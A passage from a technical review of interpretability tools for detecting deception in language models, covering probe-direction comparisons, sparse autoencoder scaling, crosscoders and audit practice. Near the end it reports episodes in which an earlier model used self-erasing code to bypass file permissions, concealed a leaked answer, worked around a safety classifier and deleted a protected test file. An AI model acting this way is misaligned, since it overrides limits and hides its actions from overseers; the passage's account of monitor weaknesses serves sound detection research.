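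No deception study appears to have scored the same data with and without the norm, and the nearest test concerns harmful prompts. Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026), in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, compute the cosine between a prompt's last-token activation and a harm direction at every layer, then classify the prompt by how the cosine changes with depth. In Llama 3.1 8B, the cosine for harmful prompts started near zero and rose above about 0.4 in late layers, while for benign prompts it stayed flat or fluctuated. Scaling the activations to unit length improved detection.

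The reason for this result may not apply to an ordinary deception probe. If a benign prompt has a cosine of 0.05 at every layer while its norm grows from 10 to 100, its projection rises from 0.5 to 5, which resembles the pattern that marks a harmful prompt. A probe that reads only one layer does not have this problem. The closest evidence for single-layer probes is the earlier finding that rescaling to unit length hardly changed accuracy on truthfulness and toxicity.

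### Comparing the directions of two probes

An auditor may want to know whether a probe trained on one kind of deception will catch another. A common shortcut is taking the cosine between the two probes' directions. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) does this for Llama 3.1 70B, comparing lies the model was instructed to tell with lies it told on its own when the scenario gave it an incentive. With directions taken from the response, the cosine was 0.519 for fabrication and 0.435 for omission. Two random directions in 8,192 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√8,192, or 0.011, so Luikham infers that the directions share a component.

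At the last token of the prompt, the same comparison gave cosines of only 0.052 and 0.008. Yet adding the instructed direction from that position to the model's activations raised the average fabrication score on the uninstructed scenarios from 6.2 to 84.8 out of 100. The two results do not strictly contradict each other, because Luikham reports the cosines at layer 35 and steered at layers 19 to 32. But they do show that a low cosine is weak evidence that one kind of deception cannot influence the other. An auditor who saw only the cosines could easily conclude that the two kinds are unrelated at that token.

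In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise correct answers on seven datasets, from general knowledge to arithmetic. In Qwen 2.5 7B, most pairs of probes had a cosine below 0.5, which they call nearly orthogonal. That is a loose threshold, since a cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees and two random directions in this model would typically have a cosine of about 0.017 in magnitude. The correlation between a pair's cosine and the change in AUROC on the other task was 0.59, so the cosine partly predicted transfer but left most of the variation unexplained.

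Researchers still use ordinary cosine. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (October 2026) describes TruthfulQA as having a distinct correctness direction, partly because the absolute cosine between that direction and one from ARC, a set of science questions, was below 0.09 in Qwen and Llama. In Gemma, the cosine was 0.302.

### Truth directions weighted by variance

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested a different cosine on a much wider range of material. They wrote or adapted true and false statements of five kinds:

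- definitional, such as the number of sides of a triangle
- empirical, such as the boiling point of water
- logical, such as what follows from two premises
- fictional, such as what a character in a novel did
- ethical, such as whether an action was wrong

They added two kinds of lying. For sycophantic lying, they asked a model science and mathematics questions, then asked again with a biography of an expert who favoured a particular answer. A response counted as a lie if the model abandoned its original answer to agree with the expert. In the expectation-inverted set, the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement went against what the user expected and counted as the lie. They also used existing tests in which models conceal insider trading, deliberately underperform or lie in a role.

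The main experiments used logistic probes at layer 33 of Llama 3.3 70B. Every probe reached an AUROC above 0.95 on the kind of data it was trained on. Probes trained on any of the five kinds of truth also worked on the other four, but scored only about 0.55 on the two new kinds of lying. The expectation-inverted probe scored about 0.28 on the five kinds of truth, well below chance. Yet a single probe trained on all the data did about as well as the best specialised probe on each dataset.

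To explain this pattern, Ying and colleagues compared directions with the Mahalanobis cosine, which weights each direction by how much the test activations vary along it. For probe directions w_A and w_B, and a matrix Σ that holds the variances and covariances of the test activations, it is:

weighted cosine = (w_Aᵀ Σ w_B) / (√(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A) × √(w_Bᵀ Σ w_B))

Suppose activations have two uncorrelated coordinates, with variances of 100 and 1. The probes (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles, so their ordinary cosine is 0. Their weighted cosine, which is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, is (100 − 1) / (100 + 1), or about 0.98. The probes differ only in the sign of the second coordinate's weight, and that coordinate varies much less than the first, so they give similar scores to most activations. For example, the activation (10, 1) scores 11 on one probe and 9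 on the other.

This matters in a large model because most of its dimensions hardly vary. Ying and colleagues estimate that their data effectively occupies fewer than 100 of the 8,192 dimensions in the main analysis, and fewer than 200 in an appendix. The remaining dimensions can largely determine the ordinary cosine between two probes while having almost no effect on what either probe detects.

Across pairs of datasets, a straight-line fit to the weighted cosine accounted for 98% of the variation in AUROC (R² = 0.98), compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. In simulations with five distributions, R² stayed above 0.95 for the weighted cosine but fell as low as 0.01 for the ordinary one.

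The plain cosine between two probes leaves out how much activations vary along particular directions. The weighted cosine includes this variance, but it doesn't depend on the overall scale of the activations or the length of either probe. If every activation became ten times longer, every entry of Σ would become 100 times larger, and that factor would cancel from the formula. Lengthening a probe's vector wouldn't change the result either. An auditor who replaced the plain cosine with a dot product would therefore account for the probes' norms but still not get the weighted cosine.

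### Why the weighted cosine follows transfer

In June 2026, Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, proved why the fit is so close to a straight line. Let w be a probe trained elsewhere, δ the difference between the two class averages in the test data, and Σ_p the average of the covariance matrices within the two classes. The probe's signal-to-noise ratio is the gap between the classes' average scores divided by the typical spread within a class:

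s = (w · δ) / √(wᵀ Σ_p w)

If the scores in each class follow a normal distribution, then

AUROC = Φ(s / √2)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x.

The next step needs the two classes to be the same size. The covariance of all the test data is then Σ_p + ¼δδᵀ. Let the reference probe be the linear direction with the highest possible signal-to-noise ratio, z. Substituting both into the formula for the weighted cosine gives:

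weighted cosine = (s / z) × √((1 + z²/4) / (1 + s²/4))

As z grows, this approaches s / √(4 + s²). AUROC and the weighted cosine are now both S-shaped functions of s, and the two curves bend in such similar ways that plotting one against the other gives nearly a straight line. The last column below is the line through the centre, 0.5 + cosine / √π:

| Signal-to-noise ratio s | Weighted cosine | AUROC | Straight line |
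|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

The paper extends the result to three models, several layers and 24 datasets on truthfulness, gender and general language tasks, with R² above 0.93 throughout. The ordinary cosine's R² was as low as 0.06. For the model and layer used in the February study, it was 0.44, compared with 0.56 in that study. The June analysis used separate data to compute directions and to measure AUROC, which may explain some of the difference.

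The straight line fits less well when its assumptions don't hold. Using only the within-class covariance lowered R² to 0.83, and using a difference-of-means probe as the reference lowered it to 0.79. In simulations, R² was 0.84 for badly unbalanced classes and 0.67 for datasets with small values of z. In the language-model data, z was always above 20. The difference-of-means result matters for deception research because Luikham's directions, and some others, are differences of means.

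The proof also limits what we can conclude from the high R². An auditor needs labelled examples of the new deception to compute the reference probe, and could use the same examples to measure the old probe's AUROC directly. A good reference probe's scores closely follow the labels, so another probe whose scores correlate with those scores will usually separate the labels too. The weighted cosine therefore describes successful transfer geometrically, but it is not independent evidence that the model uses one mechanism for both tasks.

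### Whether unrelated directions became shared

Some pairs of truth types meet all three conditions for a reversal of the verdict. In the February study, the ordinary cosine was near zero between most pairs of probes, including the definitional and empirical probes, even though the definitional probe scored 0.99 on empirical statements. An auditor who took the low cosine to mean that the directions were unrelated would have expected transfer to fail. Weighting by variance leads to the opposite prediction for the same probes and data, and the labels on the statements confirm it.

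The reversal concerns recognising truth, not whether a model is deceptive. The sycophancy probe scored only 0.60 on definitional statements, and the weighted cosine was also weak, so that pair remains poorly aligned. Training on all the datasets together did find a common direction, so the poor transfer does not rule one out.

The reversal does not overturn Azizian and colleagues' measurements. Ying and colleagues attribute the modest correlation of 0.59 in that study to the ordinary cosine, but their own results come from different datasets and mostly different models. Azizian and colleagues also measured poor transfer directly, most clearly between general knowledge and specialised subjects such as biology and mathematics. A better cosine would describe that failure more accurately, but the probes would still transfer poorly. The study's evidence from sparse probes, which use only a few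 coordinates, is weaker. Probes for different tasks used almost entirely different coordinates, but when several coordinates carry similar information, a sparse probe can use any of them. Two probes can therefore use different coordinates and still detect much the same thing.

"Shared" here means only that one probe can detect both kinds of truth, which is what a monitor needs. Ying and colleagues tested whether truth directions affect behaviour by adding them to activations in Llama 3.1 8B and measuring how far the log-probability of correct answers exceeded that of incorrect ones. Directions specific to one kind of truth raised this gap by an average of 0.05, while the general direction lowered it by 0.07. The test used factual questions, which suit some of the specific directions better, but the results don't support the idea that the model relies on the general direction.

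Nobody has published weighted cosines for the instructed and spontaneous deception directions in Luikham's study. The near-zero cosines at the last prompt token could be another case in which low-variance dimensions hide an overlap, or the directions could differ.

### Stretched coordinates and rogue dimensions

A cosine depends on the units of each coordinate, which can be arbitrary. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) shows this for recommendation models that represent users and items as vectors and predict a user's interest from their dot product. Multiplying one coordinate by 10 in every user vector and dividing the same coordinate by 10 in every item vector leaves all the predictions unchanged but changes the cosines between items. For example, the item vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98. Dividing their first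 coordinate by 10 gives (1, 1) and (1, −1), which have a cosine of 0.

One common training objective does not fix these units, so the same predictions are compatible with many different sets of cosines. In an extreme case, every item has a cosine of 0 with every other item. Steck and colleagues attribute the problem to this freedom in the objective rather than to the cosine itself, and a second objective gives unique cosines.

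Their proof covers linear models. They expect similar trouble in deep models, but coordinates can't be rescaled quite as freely in a transformer with RMSNorm, because stretching one changes the norm that divides all the others. Weighting by variance makes comparisons between probes independent of units. If an analyst stretches a coordinate and shrinks the matching entry of each probe to preserve its scores, Σ changes so that the weighted cosine stays the same.

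Rogue dimensions, a term Timkey and van Schijndel introduced in 2021, cause a related problem. They are a few coordinates with values so large or variable that they dominate cosines between activations. For example, the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98, although their second coordinates have opposite signs. If the second coordinate separates honesty from deception, the cosine barely reflects the difference. Comparisons of probe directions can have the opposite error. Two probes may agree on the few dimensions where activations vary most, but have a low cosine because they differ on the many dimensions where activations barely vary.

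The September 2026 study by Sun and colleagues tested whether the norm or a few dominant directions explained the cosine's failure in dialogue. They gave three chat models 30 personas and tried to identify the persona from the model's activations. A linear probe learned this from labels. The cosine method classified each activation by its ten nearest neighbours. The table gives AUROC, averaged over personas:

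| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.972 | 0.733 | 0.804 |
| Cosine neighbours | 0.771 | 0.556 | 0.574 |
| Cosine neighbours in 10 directions chosen with labels | 0.909 | 0.661 | 0.709 |
| Cosine neighbours in 10 directions of greatest variance | 0.749 | 0.519 | 0.537 |

Replacing the cosine with Euclidean distance, which includes the norm, changed AUROC by at most 0.02, so the lost norm did not cause the gap. Rogue dimensions do not appear to have caused it either, since removing as many as 25 of the directions of greatest variance did not help. The researchers recovered most of the lost accuracy only when they used labels to choose directions relevant to the persona.

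This study was a weak test of whether norms can matter, because the norms varied little. Their standard deviation was only 9% to 11% of the average within each model, and when norms are equal, Euclidean distance and cosine rank neighbours identically. The study also concerns personas, not deception. The ten most variable directions did worse than the full activation, which shows that high variance alone is a poor guide to relevance. The weighted cosine avoids this problem because it weights directions that probes have already learned from labels.

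### Failures that rescaling would leave in place

Some deception probes fail because they have learned the wrong direction. Natarajan and colleagues tested a probe trained on simple facts paired with prompts telling the model to be honest or deceptive. On MASK questions about known facts, the probe scored an AUROC of 0.374 in Gemma 2 9B. The best of their probes trained on more specific kinds of deception used a prompt about dishonesty under pressure and reached 0.697. Across 2,000 probes, the choice of training prompt accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance, far more than the layer or the training facts.

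Moustafa and colleagues report a more extreme case in Mistral Small 3.1 24B. When the model denied knowing how to perform a hazardous task, their logistic probe had an AUROC of 0.14 at an early layer and 0.13 at a later one, so it usually rated honest answers as more deceptive than dishonest ones. New probes trained on examples from the same dataset, using activations from a follow-up question, reached 0.94 and 0.95. Dividing a projection by the activation's norm cannot change its sign, and when norms vary by less than 10% it can reorder only activations with similar scores, so it could not turn an AUROC of 0.14 into a good one.

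Another problem is that detectors trained mostly on instructed lies are worse at detecting spontaneous ones. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), detectors separated instructed deception from truthful responses with an AUROC of 0.90 to 1.00, but the AUROC for spontaneous deception was only 0.53 to 0.72. The headline figures were 0.94 and 0.98 because they pooled both kinds, and spontaneous lies made up less than a tenth of the deceptive responses.

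The signal may also be absent from the token that the auditor examines. Luikham's probe for spontaneous deception had a balanced accuracy of 93.4% on response tokens, but only 53.0% on the last token of the prompt. Guessing would give 50%.

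## Feature activations without their scale

Unlike a probe, which detects a property that someone has already labelled, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its features from unlabelled activations. An auditor can therefore search those features for signs of deception that nobody thought to label. On each token the auditor usually sees one number per feature, called its coefficient. The unit of that number depends on how the developers trained the SAE.

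### From an activation to a list of coefficients

An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. For each feature, the encoder takes the dot product of the activation x with a learned vector, adds a learned constant and replaces a negative result with zero. This gives the feature's coefficient f_i. The decoder multiplies each coefficient by that feature's decoder vector d_i and adds up the results:

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_m d_m

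Here x̂ is the SAE's approximation of x, and b is a learned constant vector. Training minimises the error of the approximation plus a penalty that keeps most coefficients at zero:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × Σ f_i

Multiplying a decoder vector by c and dividing its coefficient by c leaves x̂ unchanged, so an SAE could make this penalty arbitrarily small by lengthening its decoder vectors, as Brzozowski and Chung (2026) note in *Aligned Training*.

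Suppose one feature has a coefficient of 8 and a decoder norm of 0.1, and another has a coefficient of 1 and a decoder norm of 3. The first adds a vector of length 0.8 to the reconstruction, and the second adds one of length 3. The first feature looks eight times as active if we compare only coefficients, but the vector it adds is only about a quarter as long.

Developers have two ways to fix the unit. They can rescale every decoder vector to length 1 after each training step, so that a coefficient equals the length of its contribution. Or, like Templeton and colleagues, they can leave the lengths free and charge for the contribution instead of the coefficient:

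penalty = λ × Σ f_i ‖d_i‖

The factor c cancels from this penalty, so training gains nothing by lengthening the vectors.

Public SAEs differ in whether they fix the lengths of their decoder vectors. *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) examined 40 features from Llama Scope, a set of SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, and found decoder norms from 0.87 to 2.14. In Gemma Scope, all 14 features examined had a norm of exactly 1. Among the Llama features, restoring the norm could swap the order of two features only if their coefficients differed by less than a factor of about 2.5, whereas the invented refund audit needed a factor of 60. The 40 features came from a dictionary of 131,072, so more extreme norms may exist, but these figures suggest that large errors of this kind are uncommon in Llama Scope.

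The same paper calls omitting the decoder norm a "silent reproducibility hazard" for steering experiments. To repeat an experiment that adds a Llama Scope feature to a model's activations, another researcher needs the norm to convert the length of the added vector into a multiple of the decoder vector.

A feature's decoder norm is the same on every token, so an auditor can ignore it when comparing one feature's activations across tokens or transcripts. The auditor can also ignore it when setting a separate threshold for each feature, such as that feature's 99th percentile. The norm matters when the auditor ranks different features against each other or applies one cutoff to all of them.

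### Shrinkage

The penalty also makes coefficients too small, and multiplying by the decoder norm does not repair this. Take a single feature with a decoder vector of length 1, and suppose the activation really contains t units of it. The SAE chooses f to minimise

(t − f)² + λf

The minimum is at f = t − λ/2, or at zero if that would be negative. With λ = 1, a true length of 3 becomes 2.5, a length of 1 becomes 0.5, and a length of 0.4 becomes 0. This effect, called shrinkage, reduces the weakest features by the largest proportion, and those are the features an auditor most needs when looking for faint signs of deception.

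Several newer sparse autoencoder (SAE) designs avoid penalising the size of activations. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, survey 138 studies and describe the main alternatives. Gated SAEs decide whether a feature is active separately from estimating how large it is. TopK SAEs keep a fixed number of coefficients for each token, and BatchTopK SAEs apply the same average limit across a batch of tokens. They ask researchers to record their decoder normalisation because it changes the scale of the coefficients.

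### The same contribution with a different effect

Even a correctly scaled contribution does not determine a feature's effect on behaviour, because training can change the layers that use it. Anthropic encountered this problem while investigating misaligned actions by Claude Mythos Preview, according to the model's system card, which describes how Anthropic tested the model.

Anthropic took transcripts in which the model had misbehaved, cut them off just before the misaligned action, and had both the pretrained model and the final one continue them. Cheating on tasks and acting beyond the user's wishes became more common during post-training, the later training that shapes a model into an assistant, while deception and concealment became slightly less common. Anthropic could not trace these changes to particular features. The causal effects of features "often changed over the course of post-training",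 and a feature's effect on behaviour did not clearly correlate with the change in its activation. Scaled contributions would not have solved the problem, because a feature could add the same vector before and after post-training and still have a different effect.

A larger contribution from a feature can have the opposite effect from a smaller one. In one transcript, an earlier version of the model searched a computer's memory for login credentials that nobody had given it. When Anthropic strengthened a feature associated with unsafe and risky code, the model often stopped, called the task unsafe and refused. When Anthropic pushed the feature in the negative direction, the model pursued the task by ordinary means. Both changes reduced the search for credentials. In some other settings, moderate strengthening made the misaligned action more likely, but at higher strengths the model mostly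 refused.

Anthropic suspects that such features carry both the idea of a transgression and a negative connotation. If so, an auditor who ranked transcripts by the scaled contribution of a "transgression" feature could rank those where the model is closest to refusing as the most dangerous. However, steering can push a feature beyond its normal range, so the ranking may be more reliable for naturally occurring activations.

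### Features that seem new after fine-tuning

Decoder norms have misled researchers most clearly in comparisons between two models. An auditor may want to know what fine-tuning added to a model, since that is where a harmful habit could have come from. The crosscoder, which Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2024, is an SAE trained on the activations of two models at once. Each feature j has a single coefficient but two decoder vectors, one for the base model and one for the chat model made from it. If the base model's vector has almost no length, the feature appears to exist only in the chat model. Lindsey and colleagues measured this with a score:

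Δ = ½ × (1 + (‖d_chat‖ − ‖d_base‖) / max(‖d_chat‖, ‖d_base‖))

The score is 1 if the base vector has length zero, 0 if the chat vector does, and 0.5 if the lengths are equal.

In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) tested whether the label is reliable. They trained a crosscoder with 73,728 features on a middle layer of the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. They labelled 3,176 features chat-only because these scored at least 0.9, which means that each feature's base vector was at most a fifth as long as its chat vector.

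The L1 penalty in this type of crosscoder multiplies each coefficient by the sum of its two decoder norms. It can produce false labels in two ways. In the first, which Minder and colleagues call Complete Shrinkage, a concept is present in the base model but contributes less there, and the penalty shrinks its base vector to zero. Adding the two norms makes this worse, because the penalty then pushes both vectors toward zero equally strongly, however short one already is. An ordinary SAE trained on the two activations joined end to end would instead penalize √(‖d_base‖² + ‖d_chat‖²). If the base vector had length 0.1 and the chat vector length 1, the push on the base vector would be only about a tenth as strong.

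The other fault is Latent Decoupling, in which the crosscoder stores one shared concept as two features, one for each model. Suppose the coefficient is 2 and both vectors have length 1. The sparsity penalty is 2 × (1 + 1) = 4 for a single shared feature and 2 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 4 for two separate features, so it doesn't favor the shared one. Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of chat-only and base-only features whose vectors had a cosine above 0.9. Some were probably duplicates of this kind, but about 60% of the pairs were active mainly in different contexts, which suggests that the two models sometimes use the same direction on different occasions.

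### Latent Scaling

To check the labels, Minder and colleagues measured how much of each chat vector the base model's activations actually contain. For inputs x_i with base activations h_base(x_i), they found the multiplier β that brings the feature closest to those activations:

β_base = the β that minimises Σ_i ‖β f(x_i) d_chat − h_base(x_i)‖²

Latent Scaling computes β_chat in the same way from the chat model's activations, then takes the ratio ν = β_base / β_chat. A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both models.

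For example, suppose a feature with a chat vector of length 1 has a coefficient of 1 on ten tokens and 0 elsewhere. The chat activation extends 4 units along the vector on all ten tokens, and the base activation extends 4 units on five of them and 0 on the other five. Then β_chat is 4, β_base is 2 and ν is 0.5. The ratio therefore depends on both how strongly and how often the concept occurs in the base model.

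Minder and colleagues applied the method separately to the part of the activation that the crosscoder reconstructed and the part it missed. A high ratio in the missed part indicates Complete Shrinkage, because the information is in the activation but the crosscoder left it out. A high ratio in the reconstructed part indicates Latent Decoupling, because other features have already supplied the information.

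Of the 3,176 chat-only labels, 2,132 (67.1%) were false by the paper's criterion of a ratio above 0.6. How many survive depends on how strict the threshold is. The table counts features for which both ratios fall below it, and compares the L1 crosscoder with one trained by the BatchTopK method:

| Both ratios below | L1 crosscoder | BatchTopK crosscoder |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 982 | 2,035 |
| 0.4 | 201 | 979 |
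| 0.2 | 13 | 301 |

The BatchTopK crosscoder limits the number of active features instead of penalising their size, so training does not reward shortening a base vector or using two features where one would do. Only 134 of its features received the chat-only label, and one of those labels was false. The counts in its column are higher than 134 because many features passed the test but had decoder norms too similar for that label.

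An intervention test supported the correction. On 512 conversations, Minder and colleagues added sets of features to the base model's activations, ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers and measured how close the output came to the chat model's own. With the BatchTopK crosscoder, the half of the features with the highest Δ closed 50% of the gap on the first nine tokens measured, compared with 6% for the half with the lowest Δ. With the L1 crosscoder, the features with the highest Δ did no better than those with the lowest. But the L1 features ranked best by Latent Scaling did nearly as well as the best BatchTopK features.

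The error was worse for narrower fine-tuning, which is closer to what an auditor might investigate. In a Gemma model trained further on medical text, 235 of the L1 crosscoder's 246 labels were false, and in a Qwen model trained further on reasoning, 58 of 59 were. An auditor following those labels would have spent nearly all their time on features the earlier model already had. The BatchTopK crosscoder labelled no features as new in either model, but in the medical model it contained 13 that passed the strictest test, so an empty list of labels did not mean training had added nothing.

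### Refusal and false information

Many of the features that the BatchTopK crosscoder labelled chat-only were easy to interpret, and several are relevant to safety. Two activate when the user states something false. Others activate on requests for harmful instructions, on stereotypes about groups of people, or when the model has just refused a request. The stereotype feature's activation was 0 on a question about building a bomb and 47.9 on a remark about disliking French people.

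Minder and colleagues steered the chat model with two of the refusal features while asking it how to make cheese. The harmful-instructions feature made the model decline, saying that cheese-making requires specific knowledge and safety precautions. The stereotype feature made it warn about harmful generalisations. Both times, the model then described the process anyway. The stereotype feature worked best at five times its maximum observed activation, while the harmful-instructions feature worked at its maximum, so scaling different features to the same multiple of their maximum does not have equal effects.

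The false-information features concern the user's errors, not the model's honesty, so an auditor should not cite them as evidence of deception. Minder and colleagues also caution that a crosscoder cannot distinguish a concept that is new to the chat model from an old one that it uses in different situations than the base model does.

The original method produced these false labels because it classified features entirely by their decoder norms, some of which training had distorted by pushing them to zero. Since the method did not omit the norm, the case fails the test for a reversal, even though Latent Scaling changed the labels on the same models, data and features, and an intervention supported the change. The case also shows that reporting a magnitude is not enough if the training objective has changed what the magnitude measures.

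### SAEs that respond too much to the norm

Naihin and Stambler argue that standard SAEs already depend too much on magnitude. They mean the norm of the activation, since the decoder vectors all have length 1. An ordinary encoder takes a dot product, so doubling an activation doubles its score for every feature before the constant is added. A TopK or BatchTopK SAE keeps only a limited number of the highest-scoring features, and on a token with a large norm these can include a poorly aligned feature.

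Their alternative gives feature i the score

s_i = e^b × ‖x‖^a × cos(x, w_i) + b_i

where w_i is the feature's encoder vector, x is the activation after subtracting the decoder's constant, and a, b and b_i are learned. If a is 1, the score is a scaled dot product, and if a is 0, the norm has no influence. Training could choose any value. With one a for all features, it settled at about 0.26. When each feature had its own, the average was about 0.08 and none exceeded 0.5. Fixing a at exactly 0 made training collapse, because the decoder then had no way to recover the size of the activation it was supposed to reconstruct. So even this SAE needs some information about the norm.

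Naihin and Stambler trained both kinds of SAE on 500 million tokens at layer 18 of Qwen3-8B and compared them on eight classification tasks, using only the best feature for each concept. Average accuracy was 0.667 with the standard score and 0.813 with the near-cosine score, although the two SAEs reconstructed activations equally well. The standard SAE was better only at sentiment, by 3.5 percentage points. Naihin and Stambler take this as a sign that the norm carries useful information about sentiment, but Aparin and Gaintseva's linear probes had detected sentiment equally well without the norm. A probe that combines thousands of coordinates can make up for a missing norm more easily than one SAE feature can.

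Of the standard SAE's 64,450 active features, 55,789 had no counterpart in the other SAE. These unmatched features had 86% of their activity on the quarter of tokens with the largest norms. An auditor who listed the most active features on such a token would probably see mainly unmatched features. Multiplying each activation by its decoder norm would not change the list, because every decoder norm is 1.

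Ablation was also more selective with the near-cosine SAE. Naihin and Stambler removed the features chosen for a concept and measured the ratio of the intended effect on the output to the collateral effect. As they removed more features, this ratio rose from 8.4 to 21.8 for the near-cosine SAE but fell from 5.6 to 1.4 for the standard one. If an auditor removes many features from a standard SAE and the model's behaviour changes, much of that change might therefore be collateral.

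The reason the near-cosine score helps is less clear. Naihin and Stambler attribute about 87% of the gain to concepts that the standard SAE never learned. Yet they report that changing only the score used to read an already trained SAE moved its accuracy to match the new score, which is hard to explain if the features were missing. The gain was much smaller in Gemma 2 2B, at 3.4 points, and it disappeared in deep layers of models that use LayerNorm. A language model rated about 20% of the features in each kind of SAE as interpretable. The tasks covered subjects such as language and programming code, but not deception. The study therefore supports reducing the influence of the norm when an auditor wants to detect a concept, but it does not show that standard SAEs miss deception in particular.

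### Important features that do not recur

Extreme magnitudes can distort ablation results too, even though setting a feature to zero removes both its coefficient and its decoder vector. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) ranked features by how much the model's prediction error rose when they set each one to zero. They then retrained the SAE from a different random start and looked for features with similar decoder vectors. In the five worst-affected models, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the 50 top-ranked features had no match (47 in GPT-2), compared with 19 to 27 of 50 features chosen at random.

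The cause is massive activations, a few enormous entries at certain token positions that are linked to attention sinks. They can be so large that 70% to 99.9% of the variance in a middle layer lies along one direction. An SAE can reconstruct that direction in many ways. For example, it can produce the vector (10, 0) from one feature with the vector (1, 0) and a coefficient of 10. It can also use two features, (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), each with a coefficient of about 8.3, because their second coordinates cancel. Removing one of the pair leaves (5, −6.7) or (5, 6.7), a large error in the second coordinate, which should be zero.

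This broken cancellation accounts for most of the top features' apparent importance. In four models, Delisle and Tan removed only the part of each top feature outside the dominant direction, and this alone produced 88% to 100% of the average damage. A feature can therefore seem vital to the model because of how one SAE happened to divide an activation.

Massive activations also inflate the usual score for an SAE's quality. The SAEs for Qwen 2.5 7B explained 99.96% of the total variance, but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. When an SAE reconstructs the dominant direction almost perfectly, the total-variance score understates the unexplained share of the remaining variance by a factor of about 1/(1 − w), where w is the dominant direction's share of the total. This factor was roughly 890 for Qwen 2.5 7B. An auditor who finds no deception feature in such an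 SAE has much less reason to be reassured than 99.96% suggests.

Penalising large coefficients solved most of the problem. In the example above, the single feature has a total coefficient of 10 and the pair has about 16.7, so the penalty favours the single feature. Adding the penalty in GPT-2 raised the share of top-50 features that recurred from 6.4% to 94.9%, with almost no change in sparsity or reconstruction error. Training the SAE with the dominant direction removed, then adding that direction back, gave recurrence rates of 73% to 99.5% in the affected models.

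Minder and colleagues recommend the opposite. They replaced a penalty on size with BatchTopK to remove false labels, but BatchTopK was among the methods that produced unstable rankings in Delisle and Tan's experiments. The two findings are compatible because Minder and colleagues worked mainly with Gemma 2 2B. The Gemma models have less dominant directions, and 87% to 92% of their top features recurred. An auditor using a BatchTopK crosscoder on a model such as Qwen 2.5 7B would have to handle the dominant direction separately.

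The features that reconstruct the dominant direction are only about 1% of the total, and nothing suggests that deception features are among them. The danger is greatest when an auditor starts from a list of the most important features and then interprets each one. Starting from features that respond to deceptive text avoids the distorted ranking, although only about half of features recur across whole SAEs.

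### Audits that cite deception features

The Mythos Preview system card describes two episodes in which earlier versions of the model covered up what they had done. In the first, the model lacked permission to edit certain files, so it inserted code into a configuration file to get around this. It designed the code to erase itself, with a comment that this would keep later file comparisons clean. Features for strategic manipulation and for concealed or deceptive actions were active as it did so. In the second, the model accidentally saw the answer to its task and submitted it without saying so. Features for avoiding suspicion were active while it widened its confidence interval to look less suspicious.

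Leaving out decoder norms would do little harm here because Anthropic uses the features to show that a concept was present at a particular moment, which means comparing each feature with its own usual level. The features add detail to a conclusion that an auditor could largely have reached from the transcripts, where the model wrote that the interval should look "tight but not implausibly tight".

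A feature's label is weaker evidence of the model's intent. In another episode, a safety classifier blocked the model from writing a dangerous permission setting into a script. The model planned to have the user add the setting at launch instead, and features for secrecy and policy violations were active. But verbal explanations of the same activations indicated that the model regarded the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic concludes that the features reflected the model getting around a check, not a belief that doing so was wrong. An auditor who counted secrecy features would have reported intent to deceive, even after correcting for scale.

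Missing features can also mislead. When the model deleted a test file it had been told not to modify, verbal explanations mentioned a grader on about 10% of tokens, but Anthropic found no SAE feature for awareness of being graded. It suspects the SAE was too limited to have learned one, in which case there is no coefficient to rescale. Anthropic says it did not test whether this awareness affected what the model wrote.

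Scale matters more when auditors select features by ranking them. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examines how training a model on a narrow set of bad examples can make it misbehave more widely. The researchers used an SAE with 2 million features, trained on a middle layer of the GPT-4o base model, and selected the features whose activations increased most after a model was trained on bad advice. Several of these features represented misaligned personas, and experiments linked them causally to the misaligned behaviour. The features whose activations decreased most included helpful-assistant personas, which were causally linked to aligned behaviour.

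This kind of ranking compares different features, so it depends on their decoder norms unless those are all equal. Suppose one feature's coefficient rises by 2 and its decoder norm is 0.5, while another's coefficient rises by 0.8 and its decoder norm is 2. The first feature ranks higher, although its contribution has grown by only 1 and the second's by 1.6. The causal experiments help catch false positives among the selected features, but they can't identify an important feature that the ranking left out.

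OpenAI researchers have since moved closer to ranking features by their effect. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) contrasts their earlier method, which selected features by differences in activation, with one based on attribution, which estimates how much each feature contributes to a given output. This is the nearest published work to rescoring the features in a misalignment audit, but it would not isolate the effect of scale, because attribution also depends on how later layers respond to each feature. No audit appears to have reported that a verdict about deception changed when it was recomputed with scaled contributions or by ablation.

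Such a test would be simple to run on an existing SAE. The auditor would multiply every coefficient by its decoder norm, see whether the list of leading features changes, and remove the features that appear on only one of the lists. Lamsiyah and colleagues explain how to do the removal without adding a new error. Replacing the whole activation with an edited reconstruction also discards everything the SAE failed to capture, so the auditor should subtract only the feature's own contribution from the original activation h:

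h′ = h − f_i d_i

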